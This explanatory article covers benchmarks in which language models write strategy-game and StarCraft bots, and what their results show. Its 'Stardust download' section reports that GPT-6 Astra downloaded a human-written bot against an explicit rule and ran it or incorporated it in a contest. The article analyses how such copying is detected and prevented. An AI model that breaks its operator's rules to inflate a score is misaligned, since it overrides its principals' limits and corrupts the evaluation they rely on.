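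| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | Large fall | A mass of cheap close-range fighters |

The developers measured the changes in win rate by having the 125 scripts from all rounds play each other in 7,750 matches outside the tournament. This is a better comparison than the tournament, where a script can improve and still win less because its opponents improved more.

Human players would recognise everything in the last column. Kiting, focused fire and early swarms are all standard, and each probably appeared many times in the models' training text. The models differed mostly in how well they turned familiar ideas into code. GLM 4.7 never programmed kiting or a rule for when to commit to a fight, and relied on picking good targets. GPT 5.2 wrote one script that won 89% of its simulated matches, and later another with 39 helper functions that finished in the bottom tenth.

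In the first round, Claude Opus 4.5 spent too much on its economy, as a human beginner might, and this left it vulnerable to GPT 5.2. Claude had corrected this by the second round, and by the fifth, GPT 5.2 was often the only model that could still win a match against it.

### Gemini 3 Pro's fall

Gemini 3 Pro had the best scripts of any model in the first round and the worst afterwards, as its average win rate dropped from 70% to 15%. Its first-round scripts were about a quarter as long as those of the two leading models, and mostly built cheap fighters and rushed the enemy base.

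Both percentages appear to come from the simulation, in which every script played the same field. If so, the win rate dropped because Gemini's later scripts were worse, not because the other models learned to stop the rush, as AlphaStar's league did. Gemini's early scripts also held up well against scripts written several rounds later. Each early script had 124 opponents, including 20 of Gemini's own weak later scripts. Even if an early script beat all 20, a 70% win rate means that it won about 64% of its other matches. A simple swarm was a good strategy in this game, and Gemini would have finished higher if it had submitted its first script five times.

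LLM Skirmish tentatively suggests that Gemini suffered from context rot, which is when a model gets worse at using its context (the text it can draw on when it replies) as the context fills up. Before writing each new script, Gemini loaded more of the previous round's results into its context than any other model did. LLM Skirmish adds that the software used to run the models may have suited Gemini badly.

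Their explanation fits the timing, since there were no results to load in the first round. But after that round Gemini also had to revise a strategy it had seen lose some matches, and a model might replace a good simple plan with a bad complicated one even if its context were nearly empty. Giving Gemini a half-page summary instead of the full results would help to separate these two explanations. If its scripts stayed good, the amount of text probably caused the decline.

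Gemini's results from any one round would have misled a study of strategies. Someone who saw only the first round would have called Gemini the best strategist of the five.

### One hour to write a StarCraft program

In September 2026, Kai McPheeters published *StarSkirmish Bench*, a similar test on a much harder game, StarCraft: Brood War. Each of ten language models had one hour to write a bot, a program that plays the game as Protoss. The model could run practice games and read a summary of each one, with the timing of buildings and the course of the fights. Each model did this five times. The bots then played against each other, against three simple demonstration bots, and against nine competitive bots written by people.

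The first version rated all these bots on the Elo scale, which gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A bot rated 400 points below another should win about one game in eleven against it. A single number can't represent the rock-paper-scissors cycles that are common in StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first among the language models, and both were rated well below Stardust, the strongest human-written bot.

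*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), the second version, published on 15 October, replaced the ratings with win rates against a fixed set of 13 bots. It also gave each model its own company's coding tool and, where possible, the highest reasoning setting. Astra came first, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, with scores between 37 and 39 out of 100.

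Astra's programs won 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots, or about 19 out of 270. People had improved those bots over years, so it is perhaps more surprising that programs made in an hour won any games than that they lost most of them. McPheeters warns that real bot tournaments are considerably harder than his test, which uses only three maps and one match-up.

The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing these bots early in the hour, while the models were still losing. Models that practised against weak bots mostly did worse, as a trained agent would. The exception was Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker opponents. This is only a correlation across nine models, and a better model may both choose harder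 practice and write better code.

The practice opponents were also the test opponents, so a model could discover that one bot never defends against a certain attack, write that attack into its program and earn points in the final games. Fable 5.1's programs, however, did fairly well against strong bots they had hardly practised against. Testing against a bot that the models couldn't practise against would show how much of each score depends on knowing the opponents.

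### The Stardust download

The incident that made StarSkirmish widely known happened in a separate, longer contest called Hillclimb. According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, Hillclimb has no one-hour limit. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each keep improving one bot and try to climb five tiers of opponents, with Stardust and another human-written bot, PurpleWave, at the top. Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could train against established bots but were explicitly ordered not to read their source code.

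On 2 October 2026, Astra downloaded Stardust. Playtech reports that Astra began running Stardust in place of its own bot, while Bauer writes that it built Stardust's code into its own work. The difference matters little for the rule, but it matters for judging how much of the resulting bot was still Astra's.

McPheeters noticed and restored Astra's code to an earlier version that contained nothing from Stardust. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft en utilisant le bot* adds that Astra had been playing opponents in the A tier, the second highest, and that McPheeters reported a few hours later that Astra's own bot was beating leading programs. On 4 October he announced a live match against Pluto, which he called the best StarCraft bot in the world, in a post reproduced in SMARTmania's *Umělé inteligenci není podvádění cizí, ve hře StarCraft chtěla vyhrát nekalým způsobem*. The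 next day, Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas para intentar vencer a los* (2026) reported that Pluto was the only opponent Astra had left to beat.

None of these accounts gives scores, so "beat" could mean a narrow majority of a few games. The later wins don't conflict with the 7% in the one-hour benchmark, because Astra had much longer to work in Hillclimb. If those wins hold up over many games, they would be a large improvement.

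The later bot may also have used ideas from Stardust. McPheeters restored the code, but a language model also works from its context and notes. If Astra had read parts of Stardust and they stayed in its context, it could have reimplemented them after the rollback. Clearing the context would prevent this, but it would also remove whatever Astra had legitimately learned from its practice games.

Playtech points out that there is no evidence that Astra was angry or made a moral decision to cheat, although much of the coverage described the download in terms of the model's feelings. The idea may have come from its training. Programmers reuse existing code whenever they can, and a model trained to complete programming tasks will have learned from many examples of this. In most jobs, using a free program that already solves the problem is the right choice, but that doesn't excuse ignoring an instruction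 that ruled it out.

### Exploiting a game and exploiting a contest

The Terran agents that flew their buildings out of reach in 2017 broke no rule. The whole trick took place on the map, so anyone watching a replay could see it. Astra's shortcut would not have been visible in a replay, because it did not change the game and Stardust would have played ordinary, very good StarCraft.

The usual checks on a surprising strategy, such as changing the opponent or repairing a bug, would therefore have missed it. Stardust is a stronger player than Astra's own bot, so it would have done better on such tests. The problem was that Hillclimb is meant to measure how well a model can write a StarCraft program, and as Clubic notes, the credit for any win with Stardust would have belonged to its author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen.

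AlphaStar could only issue commands in the game, so any exploit it found had to be in the game or its scoring. A coding model can also open files, run other programs and, if the organiser allows it, use the internet. Any of these could help it score well, sometimes in ways that have nothing to do with StarCraft.

Which code a model may copy depends partly on what the organiser permits. In the second version of the one-hour benchmark, models start with the source code of the three demonstration bots and two standard libraries, one for analysing maps and one for simulating fights. *Stardust* uses the same map library and a modified version of the same fight simulator. Models may copy these libraries into a bot, but not Stardust's decisions about when to attack, because making those decisions is the skill being tested.

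People have copied strong bots too. In 2018, they entered many slightly altered copies of Locutus in StarCraft AI tournaments. Because of this, its author added a condition to the licence for his later bot, *Stardust*. Others may use the code, but they need his written consent to enter modified versions in StarCraft AI competitions. Copying the strongest bot is thus an old way to do well in these competitions, and Astra's choice was less original than the headlines suggested.

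A sudden improvement can be a sign that a model has copied an existing bot. A bot that normally wins 7% of its games against an opponent has only about a one-in-a-million chance of winning at least half of 18 games. But a real breakthrough in the code would produce the same jump, so an organiser also has to compare the new code with existing bots or check the record of what the model downloaded.

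This case is simpler to prevent. In the October version of the one-hour benchmark, McPheeters turned off the coding tools' web search and gave the models no other internet access. A model can still write a bad bot, or one that exploits a weakness in its practice opponents, but it can't download Stardust.
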